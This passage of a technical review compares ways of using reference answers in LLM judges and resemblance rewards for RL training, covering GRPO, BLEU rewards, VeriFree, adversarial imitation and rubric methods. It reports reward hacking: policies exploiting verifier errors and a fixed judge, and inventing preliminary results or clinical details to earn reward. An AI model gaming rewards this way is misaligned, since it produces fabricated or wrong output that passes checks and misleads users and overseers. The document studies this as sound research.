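| 10% | 59% | 17% |
| 60% | 10% | 2% |

For a policy that solves one problem in ten, most of general-verifier's rewards would go to wrong answers. GRPO makes this worse when rewards are rare. The researchers used groups of 32, and if the verifier accepts only one answer in a group, that answer gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, whether or not it is correct. Error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower than in these contested cases, so the calculation only illustrates how a policy could learn to write answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. The fall in AIME scores is consistent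 with such reward hacking, though Aggarwal and colleagues don't trace it to particular answers.

GPT-OSS-120B, the best verifier, also wrote the problems and the reference answers. The researchers kept an answer when at least five of the model's eight attempts agreed on it. The model was therefore checking the policy against its own solutions, which may have helped it recognize equivalent forms better than the other two verifiers did.

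Training could still suffer when the judge had a correct answer in its prompt but couldn't use it. In the RLLM experiments, two reference-based verifiers did worse than judges with no reference. Policies trained with math-verify and general-verifier averaged 35.67 and 37.67 on mathematics, compared with 38.84 when an untrained copy of the policy judged its answers without references. This suggests that the developer of a group-rank judge should first check whether it can recognize a good answer in an unfamiliar form. If it can't, the reference may make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

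### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

The usual evidence for showing a judge the reference answer is that it makes the judge more accurate, so it matters how well accuracy predicts training results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against every criterion in a rubric, and the weighted total became the reward in GRPO. The judges saw no reference answers and didn't rank groups, but the experiment varied how they judged and measured both their accuracy and the performance of the policies trained on their rewards.

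One change replaced the true-or-false verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues tried this with two judges and two small policies, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on four test sets. The table compares the two scoring methods.

| Judge | Accuracy of ratings | Tests on which ratings trained a better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
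| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

The judge that became more accurate mostly trained worse policies, while the judge that became less accurate mostly trained better ones. This reversal is less solid than it looks. Accuracy isn't quite comparable between the two formats, because a close rating earns partial credit and a true-or-false verdict doesn't. Three stronger models, not humans, supplied the correct labels. Many of the differences between policies are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Ratings won 10 of the 16 tests overall, and they would win at least that many about 23% of the time if each test were a coin flip.

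Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ratings separating more answers. With true-or-false verdicts, between 26% and 38% of the pairs of answers in a group received the same reward. In up to 8% of groups, every answer did, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. A reward that distinguishes the answers may therefore be more useful for training than a slightly more accurate one that often produces ties.

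When the researchers changed other parts of the judging, accuracy and training results did change in the same direction. Asking for the verdict before the explanation made the judge most accurate in five of eight settings and gave the best policy in 12 of 16 tests. Checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced a worse policy in 10 of 16 tests. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. A group-rank judge also makes many judgments in one call, though about answers instead of criteria, and a long reference gives it more to read.

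Reward models show a similar mismatch between benchmark scores and training gains. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a policy with Skywork-Reward-V2, the public reward model with the highest score on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The policy's mathematics average rose only from 35.20 to 35.96. Using Qwen3-1.7B, a small model not trained for judging, as the judge instead raised the average to 38.84.

Ties are less of a concern for a group-rank judge, because a strict ranking gives each answer a different rank. A reference has no ties to break, so it can improve training only by helping the judge put the answers in a better order.

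## Training methods that reward resemblance to the reference

Some training methods reward only resemblance to the reference, which is an unwanted bias in a group-rank judge. They show what might happen if such a judge ranked answers by resemblance alone. Shi and colleagues' runs with ROUGE and BERTScore suggested that the policy can still improve when it trains on answers written beforehand. The policies discussed below wrote new answers throughout training.

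A policy rewarded for resembling the references might copy their wording, match their content in its own words, or end up better than they are. A reward meant to produce one of these outcomes can produce another, so a study's measurements matter as much as its reward.

### Word overlap as the only reward

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used GRPO with one of the crudest measures of resemblance available. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of an answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference:

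BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that the reference contains, p₂ is the same share for runs of two words, and so on. The penalty applies only to answers shorter than the reference, and an answer half as long keeps about 37% of its score.

BLEU gives higher scores to answers whose wording matches the reference, and matching wording often means matching content. For example, when a user asked for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, the answer with the right figure and a label for each language overlapped more with the reference than an answer with wrong figures did. On 889 such pairs of answers from a public chat site, BLEU with five references agreed with the user's preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

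Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 for which the untrained policy's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came from an existing SFT dataset, and people had written about 45% of those in the larger pool. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
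|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, earlier SFT only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced scores within about two and a half points of those from the reward model on all three policies. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by only 1.0 point and lowered the smaller one's by 4.3, so the gains from BLEU came from rewarding overlap with the references. But SFT on the same references did better than BLEU on both Qwen models when trained for the same number of steps. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, these scores give a developer who only wants the policy to resemble good references little reason to prefer reinforcement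 learning to SFT.

With Qwen2.5-7B, answers averaged 686 tokens after training with BLEU and 947 after SFT, and the BLEU-trained model's answers were less repetitive. They were also more factual on two of three question sets than answers from models trained with SFT or the reward model. On creative tasks, where rewarding resemblance should do the most harm, the model trained with BLEU scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the one trained with the reward model and 60.4 for the one trained with SFT.

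Training with BLEU also didn't make the policy sound like the references in every respect. The 7-billion-parameter policy began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. GRPO seems to have strengthened a habit from the model's earlier training.

When a model is rewarded for resembling a reference, an excellent reference can still be a bad target. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, training with the dataset's own references gave an average score of 45.3, while training with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34.6, barely above the untrained model. Gemini was one of the strongest models that wrote references, but its answers averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512 during training. Much of the reward probably depended on matching a length the policy couldn't reach.

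Rewarding resemblance also stopped helping once the policy's answers resembled the references. After training on the 1,000 prompts where its answers overlapped most with the references, the policy averaged 33.4, slightly less than before. These prompts may have differed from the harder ones in other ways, but the result fits the argument that a bonus for resemblance is most useful early in training.

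### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the reference

A softer kind of resemblance reward applies only to the final answer, so the reasoning before it need not resemble the reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy writes out its reasoning and a final answer to a question. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the policy assigns to it after that reasoning. This probability is the reward, so the method needs no judge.

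Let z be the reasoning and y* the reference answer. The policy writes z with probability P(z) and then gives y* with probability P(y* | z). Training maximizes the average reward:

J = Σ P(z) × P(y* | z), summed over all possible z

The gradient, written ∇, is the change to the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. By the product rule:

∇J = Σ [P(y* | z) × ∇P(z) + P(z) × ∇P(y* | z)]

Because ∇P = P × ∇log P, both terms contain the factor P(z) × P(y* | z). Summing over z with weight P(z) is the same as averaging over reasoning that the policy samples, so:

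∇J = average of P(y* | z) × [∇log P(z) + ∇log P(y* | z)]

The first term in the brackets makes the sampled reasoning more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second is the SFT update on the reference answer, weighted by the probability the policy already assigns to that answer rather than by a constant 1.

If only one string counts as correct, this gradient has the same average as the gradient from a program that checks the policy's answer. It's also less noisy. When some reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time, the checker returns 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy samples, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time.

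In practice, VeriFree subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other samples in the group, but only in the first term. For a group of four:

| Sample | Probability of the reference | Push on the reasoning | SFT weight on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.53 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.27 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.27 | 0.2 |

If all four probabilities were 0.8, the training signal for the reasoning would disappear, as it does under GRPO, but training would still raise the probability of the reference answer. GCPO also trains on the reference text, but only when every answer in the group has failed.

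The weight on the SFT term matters. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, set it to 1 however poor the reasoning is. If the policy reasons that 7 apples are left and the reference answer is 6, they still train it to write 6 after that reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on their general dataset, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and JEPO's policy became worse than the untrained model. On cleaner mathematics data, the six-benchmark average was 56.4% with JEPO, 55.6% with LaTRO, 59.0% with VeriFree and 58.4% with a rule-based checker.

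The main comparison used about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The rival method trained the policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that compared the policy's answers with the references.

| Policy | Reward | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond | Six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Verifier | 47.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | VeriFree | 46.9 | 24.8 | 30.3 | 39.8 |
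| Qwen3-4B | Verifier | 63.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriFree | 63.5 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verifier | 65.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriFree | 67.2 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 57.6 |

The two methods score similarly on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which are large multiple-choice tests across many subjects, with VeriFree slightly ahead for the larger policies. The smallest policy did better with the verifier on GPQA-Diamond and mathematics. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, most of VeriFree's lead in mathematics comes from GSM8K, where the policy trained with the verifier scored slightly below the untrained model. The verifier may also be a weak baseline, since it seems to be the same general-verifier that damaged a policy in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments.

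These tests measure whether the policy reaches the right content, but the reward depends on the exact string. For one training question, the policy answered "Cepheid variables" and the reference was "cepheid variable stars". A verifier can accept both, but VeriFree rewards only the probability of the reference's wording. In a mathematics experiment, adding other correct forms of each answer to the training data helped slightly.

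Relying on exact strings causes little trouble here because Zhou and colleagues kept only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. If a policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, it gives a six-token answer a probability of 0.53 and a 200-token answer less than one in a billion. VeriFree also worked when trained on a dataset that included longer answers, scoring 63.2 on MMLU-Pro against 62.8 for a verifier-trained model that used the same data, but the questions in that dataset still had definite answers. If the method were applied to an essay, both terms of the gradient would be close to zero.

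### Training a judge to recognize references

BLEU and VeriFree compare the policy's work with the reference for the same prompt. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that doesn't see that reference when it scores an answer. The method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains the judge alongside the policy. The judge reads a prompt and one answer, without the policy's reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the references rather than the policy. GRPO uses that probability as the policy's reward.

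The approach comes from adversarial imitation learning, which researchers first developed for control tasks. According to Bou and colleagues, earlier versions for reasoning models needed a verifier or expert reasoning, focused on copying a stronger model, or performed worse than training with a verifier.

It's possible to work out what a perfect judge would do. Suppose that, for some prompt, a given answer has probability p_ref among the references and p_policy among the policy's answers, and that the judge trains on equal numbers of both. Its training favours the score D that maximizes:

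p_ref × log D + p_policy × log(1 − D)

The derivative, p_ref / D − p_policy / (1 − D), is zero when:

D = p_ref / (p_ref + p_policy)

The score depends on how common an answer is in each set, not on its quality. The table shows an invented prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Share of references | Share of policy's answers | Perfect judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | 60% | 80% | 0.43 |
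| Less usual approach | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Better approach, absent from references | 0% | 10% | 0 |

Unlike a judge that prefers typical answers, a judge that scores resemblance to the reference rewards the less common approach until the policy uses it 40% of the time. But it never rewards the better approach, because no reference uses it.

If the judge keeps up with the policy, the policy's average reward is:

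average of D = 1/2 − 1/4 × Σ (p_ref − p_policy)² / (p_ref + p_policy)

The sum is zero only when the two distributions match, so the reward is highest when they do. Every answer then scores 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the scores provide no further training signal. A real judge's scores would still vary a little around 0.5, and GRPO would scale those random differences up to advantages of the usual size.

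### When passing for a reference requires being right

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks that a program can check, but they used the program only to measure results. The policy had to multiply four-digit numbers, combine given numbers to reach a target (Countdown), or work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown | Molecular formulas |
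|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| GRPO with the checking program | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

The Countdown column shows the average reward, which gives some credit for wrong answers in the correct format. Margins of error are about two to three points, so RAL with the larger judge roughly tied with the checking program on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third. It also trained for longer than the runs with the checking program.

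On multiplication and molecular formulas, the reference is the only right answer. Once the judge learns to detect superficial resemblance, such as a number with the right count of digits, the policy can pass for a reference only by getting the content right. On Countdown, which has several correct solutions, the judge could still tell the policy's answers from the references late in training. Bou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the policy found different solutions from GPT-5.5, which wrote the references. If so, the judge marked down some correct answers for differing from the reference.

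The comparison with SFT mainly shows the effect of letting the model reason before it answers. The references gave only the product, so SFT trained the model to write the answer immediately, and it was almost never right. RAL let the model work through the multiplication first and reinforced whatever reasoning ended in a convincing answer. SFT on worked solutions would have been a fairer test of imitation. SFT beat RAL by 13 points on molecular formulas, where it apparently could manage without written reasoning.

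Reasoning before answering doesn't help under every resemblance reward. When Chang and colleagues required the policy to reason first and computed BLEU only on the answer, the benchmark average fell from 45.3 to 38.6. Most of the prompts were writing tasks, which may need less reasoning than multiplication does.

### A reference in the prompt of a fixed judge

In one experiment by Bou and colleagues, the policy had to write a plausible abstract for a research paper, with no topic given. All the references were biomedical abstracts. In one run, a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the policy's abstract next to a randomly chosen reference and had to pick the real one. The judge's prompt also named the biomedical field. The policy earned reward whenever Haiku chose wrongly.

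The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic. The policy had found something that Haiku wrongly favored and kept repeating it. In the other run, which trained a smaller judge alongside the policy, almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first but then recovered to near its starting level.

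Haiku had to detect a fake rather than judge quality, and the reference wasn't an answer to any particular question, so its task was harder than a normal reference-guided judge's. Still, the experiment shows that a reference in the prompt doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking when the judge stays fixed and the policy keeps changing.

The last experiment used real grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote an abstract from only a proposal's title. Evaluators saw it beside the real abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. The table shows how often they were wrong. Guessing would give 50%.

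| Source of the abstracts | Five language models as evaluators | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| SFT | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The human evaluators, who had or were studying for biomedical PhDs, couldn't tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The trained policy fooled them 55% of the time, with a margin of error of nine points, but the same policy had already fooled them 44% of the time before training. The commercial models weren't trained on these abstracts, so their lower scores may only reflect a different writing style.

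The policy learned to match the general character of a grant abstract. One title concerned a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury. The real proposal was about particles made with substances such as tellurium and caffeic acid. The policy, which saw only the title, described a different treatment and claimed, without any data, that preliminary studies in mice had already shown it to outperform a leading candidate drug. Real abstracts report preliminary results, so a reward for resemblance encourages the policy to invent them.

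### Can the policy become better than its references?

None of these methods rewards an answer for being better than the reference. BLEU is highest for a word-for-word copy, VeriFree's reward is highest when the policy is certain to give the reference answer, and RAL's is highest when nobody can tell the policy's answer from the reference. The references in RAL's checkable tasks were already correct, so the policy could not exceed them. If the policy fooled evaluators more than half the time on the grant abstracts, that would mean its text looked more authentic than the real abstracts, but not necessarily that it proposed better science.

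A policy trained to resemble its references can still happen to outperform the model that wrote them. In one of Chang and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the references, and Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a reward for word overlap with them. The trained policy averaged 41.9 on the four benchmarks, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 40.1 elsewhere in the paper. This lead is small and could be chance, since the policy was ahead on two benchmarks and slightly behind on the other two. A real lead is plausible, though, because Qwen already had abilities that the references didn't show, and the overlap reward may only have taught it to answer in a suitable form. SFT can draw out existing abilities in the same way, so this doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

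## Ways to use a reference without rewarding resemblance

A reference answer contains information that helps a judge catch errors, but it also has a form (its wording, order, length and choice of approach) that the judge can match answers against. This suggests giving the judge the information without the form. Several designs are meant to do this, but each loses something because the two are hard to separate completely.

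An invented example helps to compare them. A user writes, "I take warfarin and I've had a headache since this morning. What can I take?" Warfarin prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. The reference answer is sound. It recommends paracetamol, warns against ibuprofen and aspirin because they raise the risk of bleeding further, and advises telling the clinic that monitors the warfarin if the user needs painkillers for more than a few days. The judge has to rank two answers:

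- The near copy follows the reference almost word for word, but it states that ibuprofen is safe with food.
- The reorganised answer opens with a warning that the reference lacks. A sudden, severe headache, or one that follows a blow to the head, could mean bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care. It then recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen and aspirin, but doesn't mention the clinic.

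The reorganised answer is better, because the near copy's error could cause serious bleeding. A judge that uses the reference to check facts should notice the error, but one that looks for the closest match could easily prefer the near copy.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads the question and the reference and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge sees the criteria and the policy's answer, but not the reference. One version checks each criterion separately:

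reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. For the warfarin question, a rubric drawn from the reference might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Near copy | Reorganised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Advises telling the clinic about longer use | 0.7 | Yes | No |
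| Reward | | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The better answer scores higher only because of the weights. With equal weights, both would score 0.67. The emergency warning gets no credit because it isn't in the reference. A rubric based on a reference leaves out the reference's wording, but it can still miss useful points that the reference omitted.

Another version, which worked better overall, gives the judge the whole list and has it return a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading rubrics. They tested the policies on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

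| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge sees neither reference nor rubric | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge sees the reference | 31.7% |
| GRPO, rubrics written without the reference | 32.0% |
| GRPO, rubrics written from the reference | 35.9% |
| GRPO, rubrics written by humans | 34.8% |

Using the reference to write a rubric led to a HealthBench score 4.2 points higher than showing the reference to the judge. This is the most direct training evidence for the conditional position, although the judge scored answers one at a time and didn't rank groups. The test may also favour rubrics, because HealthBench grades answers against a rubric. According to the paper, even the weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge that saw the reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different score, 37.2%, for what appears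 to be the same reference-based method, so differences of about a point could be noise.

The reference may also contribute less than the table suggests. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without a reference, the policy scored 34.2%, close to the 35.9% from o3-mini's rubrics with one. In one published example from the science data, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric's seven criteria cover topics such as polarity and solubility constants, so most of the rubric must have come from the question and the model that wrote it.

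A rubric can also preserve the reference's approach. For a question about treating severe acidosis, the reference calculates a total of 780 units of bicarbonate and recommends giving about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric requires both numbers. An answer that justified a different cautious dose would lose credit on an essential criterion, even though the judge never saw the reference.

### Limiting how the judge uses the reference

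The five simpler designs below keep all or part of the reference but restrict its role. None of the papers discussed so far train policies with them on open-ended tasks, though a dedicated search might find papers that do.

A developer could show the judge only a short list of facts from the reference and tell it to penalise contradictions. Unlike with a rubric, an answer wouldn't lose marks for omissions. The near copy contradicts the fact about ibuprofen and the reorganised answer contradicts nothing, so the better answer should win, and the judge can still credit the emergency warning. But a vague answer also contradicts nothing, so the judge must decide without help whether an answer is complete. The closest training evidence comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which tested rubrics with only the essential criteria. The policy trained with them scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full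 rubrics, which suggests that the less critical criteria are useful too.

An even stricter option is to show the judge only the reference's final answer. This suits mathematics, where Aggarwal and colleagues' verifiers compared final results with references. In the warfarin example, the reference's final answer would be "paracetamol". Both answers being judged recommend it, so the comparison would miss the dangerous advice about ibuprofen.

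Another option is to place the reference among the candidates without a label, as Yang and colleagues sometimes did when training their judge. The judge ranks it with the others, and training uses only the positions of the policy's answers. This avoids the bias that a label can introduce. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges rating identical text differently when told that it is a revised or optimised version. But removing the label also removes the reference's authority. The judge would see that the near copy disagrees with two other answers about ibuprofen, but if it knew nothing about warfarin, it couldn't tell which was right. An unlabelled reference would therefore be least useful to judges that lack the relevant knowledge, even though they need a reference most.

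The reference can also be used only to decide which answers pass. One judge uses it to sort the answers into passes and failures, and another ranks the answers within each set without seeing it. Every pass then ranks above every failure. If answers fail only for serious errors, the near copy fails and the reorganised answer passes, even if the second judge would have ranked the near copy higher. Niu and colleagues did something similar in their mathematics experiments, always ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

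This confines resemblance bias to the decision about whether an answer passes, since likeness to the reference no longer matters once two answers have passed. But a biased first judge could still fail good answers for being unusual. The pass mark also has no effect when the whole group passes or fails, and adding a bonus for passing wouldn't help, because GRPO would cancel it out.

Finally, a developer could drop the reference for prompts where the policy's answers are already better than it. Rewarding resemblance does the most harm on those prompts, and the reference is least useful to the judge. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so some prompts can use a judge that sees the reference and others a judge that doesn't, and the two judges' scores don't need to be on the same scale.

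It is hard to tell when the policy has overtaken the reference. A policy exactly as good as the reference would win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time by chance, but at least 12 of 16 only 4% of the time. The developer therefore needs more answers than one small group provides, and a judge that can recognise an answer better than the reference, preferably one that compares the two without knowing which is which. In the warfarin example, a judge without the reference has to rank the answers using its own medical knowledge. If most of the policy's answers include the emergency warning but some still recommend ibuprofen, the developer might drop the reference while the judge still needs it to catch that error.

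### References that suit more than one answer

Several dissimilar references would make it harder for a judge to treat one approach as the standard. For the warfarin question, one might open with the emergency warning and another with the painkillers. A judge told to reward the closest match to any reference could still pick the near copy. If it instead looks for points on which all the references agree, the near copy fails on ibuprofen, and the judge has less reason to penalise an unusual order. The drawback is having to find several good answers that really differ.

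Paraphrases of one answer help less because every version has the same content. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that rewrites a human reference ten times and averages the scores. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the correlation with human ratings of story endings rose from 0.25 with the original reference to 0.27 with the rewrites, but it was 0.33 with no reference.

RevisEval creates a new reference by having a model revise the answer under review to fix its faults. The judge then compares the original with the revision. When two answers compete, the model revises one, chosen at random, and uses the other as guidance. The table gives GPT-4's agreement with human preferences. Its fixed reference is GPT-4's own answer to the prompt.

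| Benchmark | No reference | Fixed reference | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

The fixed reference hurt performance on AlpacaFarm, a set of varied open-ended requests, while the revised one helped. The fixed reference did slightly better on LLMBar, where Zhang and colleagues suggest that each instruction has a single best response. The similarity between the reference and the answers seems to explain part of this pattern. Human references raised the judge's performance by 20% on translation, where they were very similar to the answers under review, and cut it by 26% on stories, where the similarity was lowest.

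A good reviser would change only the claim about ibuprofen in the near copy, which would expose the error. But RevisEval doesn't give the reviser an outside reference, so a reviser that would itself call ibuprofen safe would leave the error in place. A developer could give the reviser the gold answer as a source of facts and have it keep each answer's structure. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this version, nor did they test policies trained with their judges.

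The method is also awkward for groups. When Zhang and colleagues revised each answer in a pair separately, each revision gave an advantage to the answer it came from. Revising a randomly chosen answer would still give that answer an advantage, but the kind of answer that benefits would vary from group to group. Over many groups, the advantage should act more like noise than like the steady bias from a fixed reference.

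### Building a reference from the policy's own answers

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, start without any reference. For each prompt:

- The policy writes eight answers.
- A frozen copy of the initial model merges them into one answer, without seeing the prompt.
- The same frozen copy turns the merged answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria.
- GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the criteria. The share it meets becomes its reward in GRPO.

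The paper calls the frozen model an "anchor", but freezing it only keeps the merging model constant. The merged answer still changes as the policy's answers change.

The table shows scores on 500 HealthBench conversations. In the "direct match" runs, a judge decided whether each answer was equivalent to the merged answer.

| Model | Before training | Rubrics from merged answer | Direct match | Physicians' rubrics | SFT on merged answers |
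|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Rubrics beat direct matching for all three models, and training with direct matching left Llama far worse than before. This supports extracting criteria from a reference instead of rewarding equivalence to it. But the matching judge had to give a strict yes or no, and two good pieces of health advice are rarely equivalent. A judge that saw the merged answer and ranked the group by quality might have done much better.

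The merged answer did help. With Llama, rubrics written from it gave a score of 0.38, compared with 0.34 for rubrics written from the question alone. The trained policies also scored higher than the untrained models' merged answers, which scored 0.39 for Gemma, 0.42 for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama, although the difference for Qwen is within the error.

In the warfarin example, if one of the eight answers includes the emergency warning that the human reference lacks, the merged answer may keep it and the rubric may then require it. But if most of the answers call ibuprofen safe, the rubric may require that claim instead. Merging can sometimes correct a shared mistake. On about 1% of questions in a mathematics benchmark, the merged answer was right although all eight originals were wrong. *Do Before You Judge* recommends self-made references mainly for judges that are already accurate in the subject,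 and the same caution applies here.

In one of the published rubrics, invented details became requirements. A user asked for a hospital admission note and supplied the patient's details, which included warfarin but no other medicine. The rubric, generated by Qwen 3 4B, requires the note to list a statin and to record that the patient had no recent travel, falls or head injury. The user had mentioned none of these, so a policy trained on such a rubric earns reward for inventing them.

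Gains also stop once the policy's answers become similar, because merging them adds little. By the end of training, the merged answers were barely better than the policy's own. An outside reference doesn't have this limit, since it can contain something the policy would never write.

### Giving the rubric to a teacher instead of a judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, remove the judge from training. They make two copies of a model. The student sees only the prompt and writes one answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

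loss = average over tokens of the difference between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities

The student still learns by imitation, but it imitates the teacher's next-word predictions rather than a reference text. If the student has written "Ibuprofen is", a teacher that has seen the warfarin rubric should favour "not" as the next word. Training corrects the error where it occurs, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The method never ranks the near copy against the reorganised answer.

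Rezaei and colleagues compared the teacher method with GRPO on four models, using the same rubrics for both and GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge. The teacher method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical tests and 4.9 on science, and GRPO raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. The results are effectively tied, but GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical data, while the teacher method needed none. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO took Qwen-2.5-7B to 39.2% on science, compared with 35.9% for the teacher method.

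Rezaei and colleagues also compared showing the teacher a rubric with showing it a complete answer written to satisfy that rubric. On the medical test, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 36.8% when the teacher saw the rubric and 34.0% when it saw the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.4% and 25.3%. They suggest that a single answer may omit criteria, commit to one structure or carry stylistic quirks. The same model had written those answers, so an expert's reference might have done better.

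Their results also show a drawback of using rubrics with a judge. They had a language model extract and check the medical claims in Qwen-2.5-7B's answers. GRPO raised the average number of claims per answer from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share that were false from 30.5% to 45.1%, so false claims rose from about five per answer to roughly 17. With the teacher method, answers averaged 25.8 claims, of which 35.1%, or about nine, were false. A rubric that mostly rewards mentioning things encourages longer answers, and the extra material can be wrong. A fact list or an error-based pass mark might limit this, but neither can catch false claims about matters the reference doesn't cover.

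The teacher method is limited by what the model can do with the rubric in its prompt. On the medical data, seeing the rubric raised the untrained models' scores by 43 to 46 points, but training transferred only about a fifth of that gain to the student.

### Testing a judge before training

Ordinary accuracy tests can hide resemblance bias, because the better answer is often also the one more like the reference. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a test of this kind, which pairs each of 3,027 clinician-approved health answers with a worse version that the model o3 made, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle error. If the approved answer is also the reference, a judge that only measures resemblance will always choose correctly.

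These flawed copies are still useful as half of an audit. The other half is a better answer that doesn't look like the reference. The audit could work as follows:

- Collect prompts with trusted references, and make a flawed near copy of each reference.
- For each prompt, find an answer that takes a different approach. Keep the pair only if experts who haven't seen the reference agree that this answer is better than the near copy.
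- Build control pairs in which the better answer is the one that resembles the reference.
- Have the judge rank every pair with and without the reference, in both orders, using the prompt planned for training. If training will use groups of four, add two other answers.

If seeing the reference makes a judge better on the control pairs but worse on the conflicting ones, the judge may be rewarding resemblance. The noise-and-bias model shows how large this effect could be. Across all pairs, the judge with the reference ordered 77% correctly, compared with 68% for the judge without it. When the worse answer is two standard deviations more like the reference, the judge with the reference orders only 20% of pairs correctly, while the judge without it still orders 68% correctly.

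The reference should be presented the same way throughout. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an effect it calls "reference answer score bias" changed the distribution of judges' scores substantially, and more than reordering the scoring rubric did. Small samples can also mislead. With 200 pairs and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

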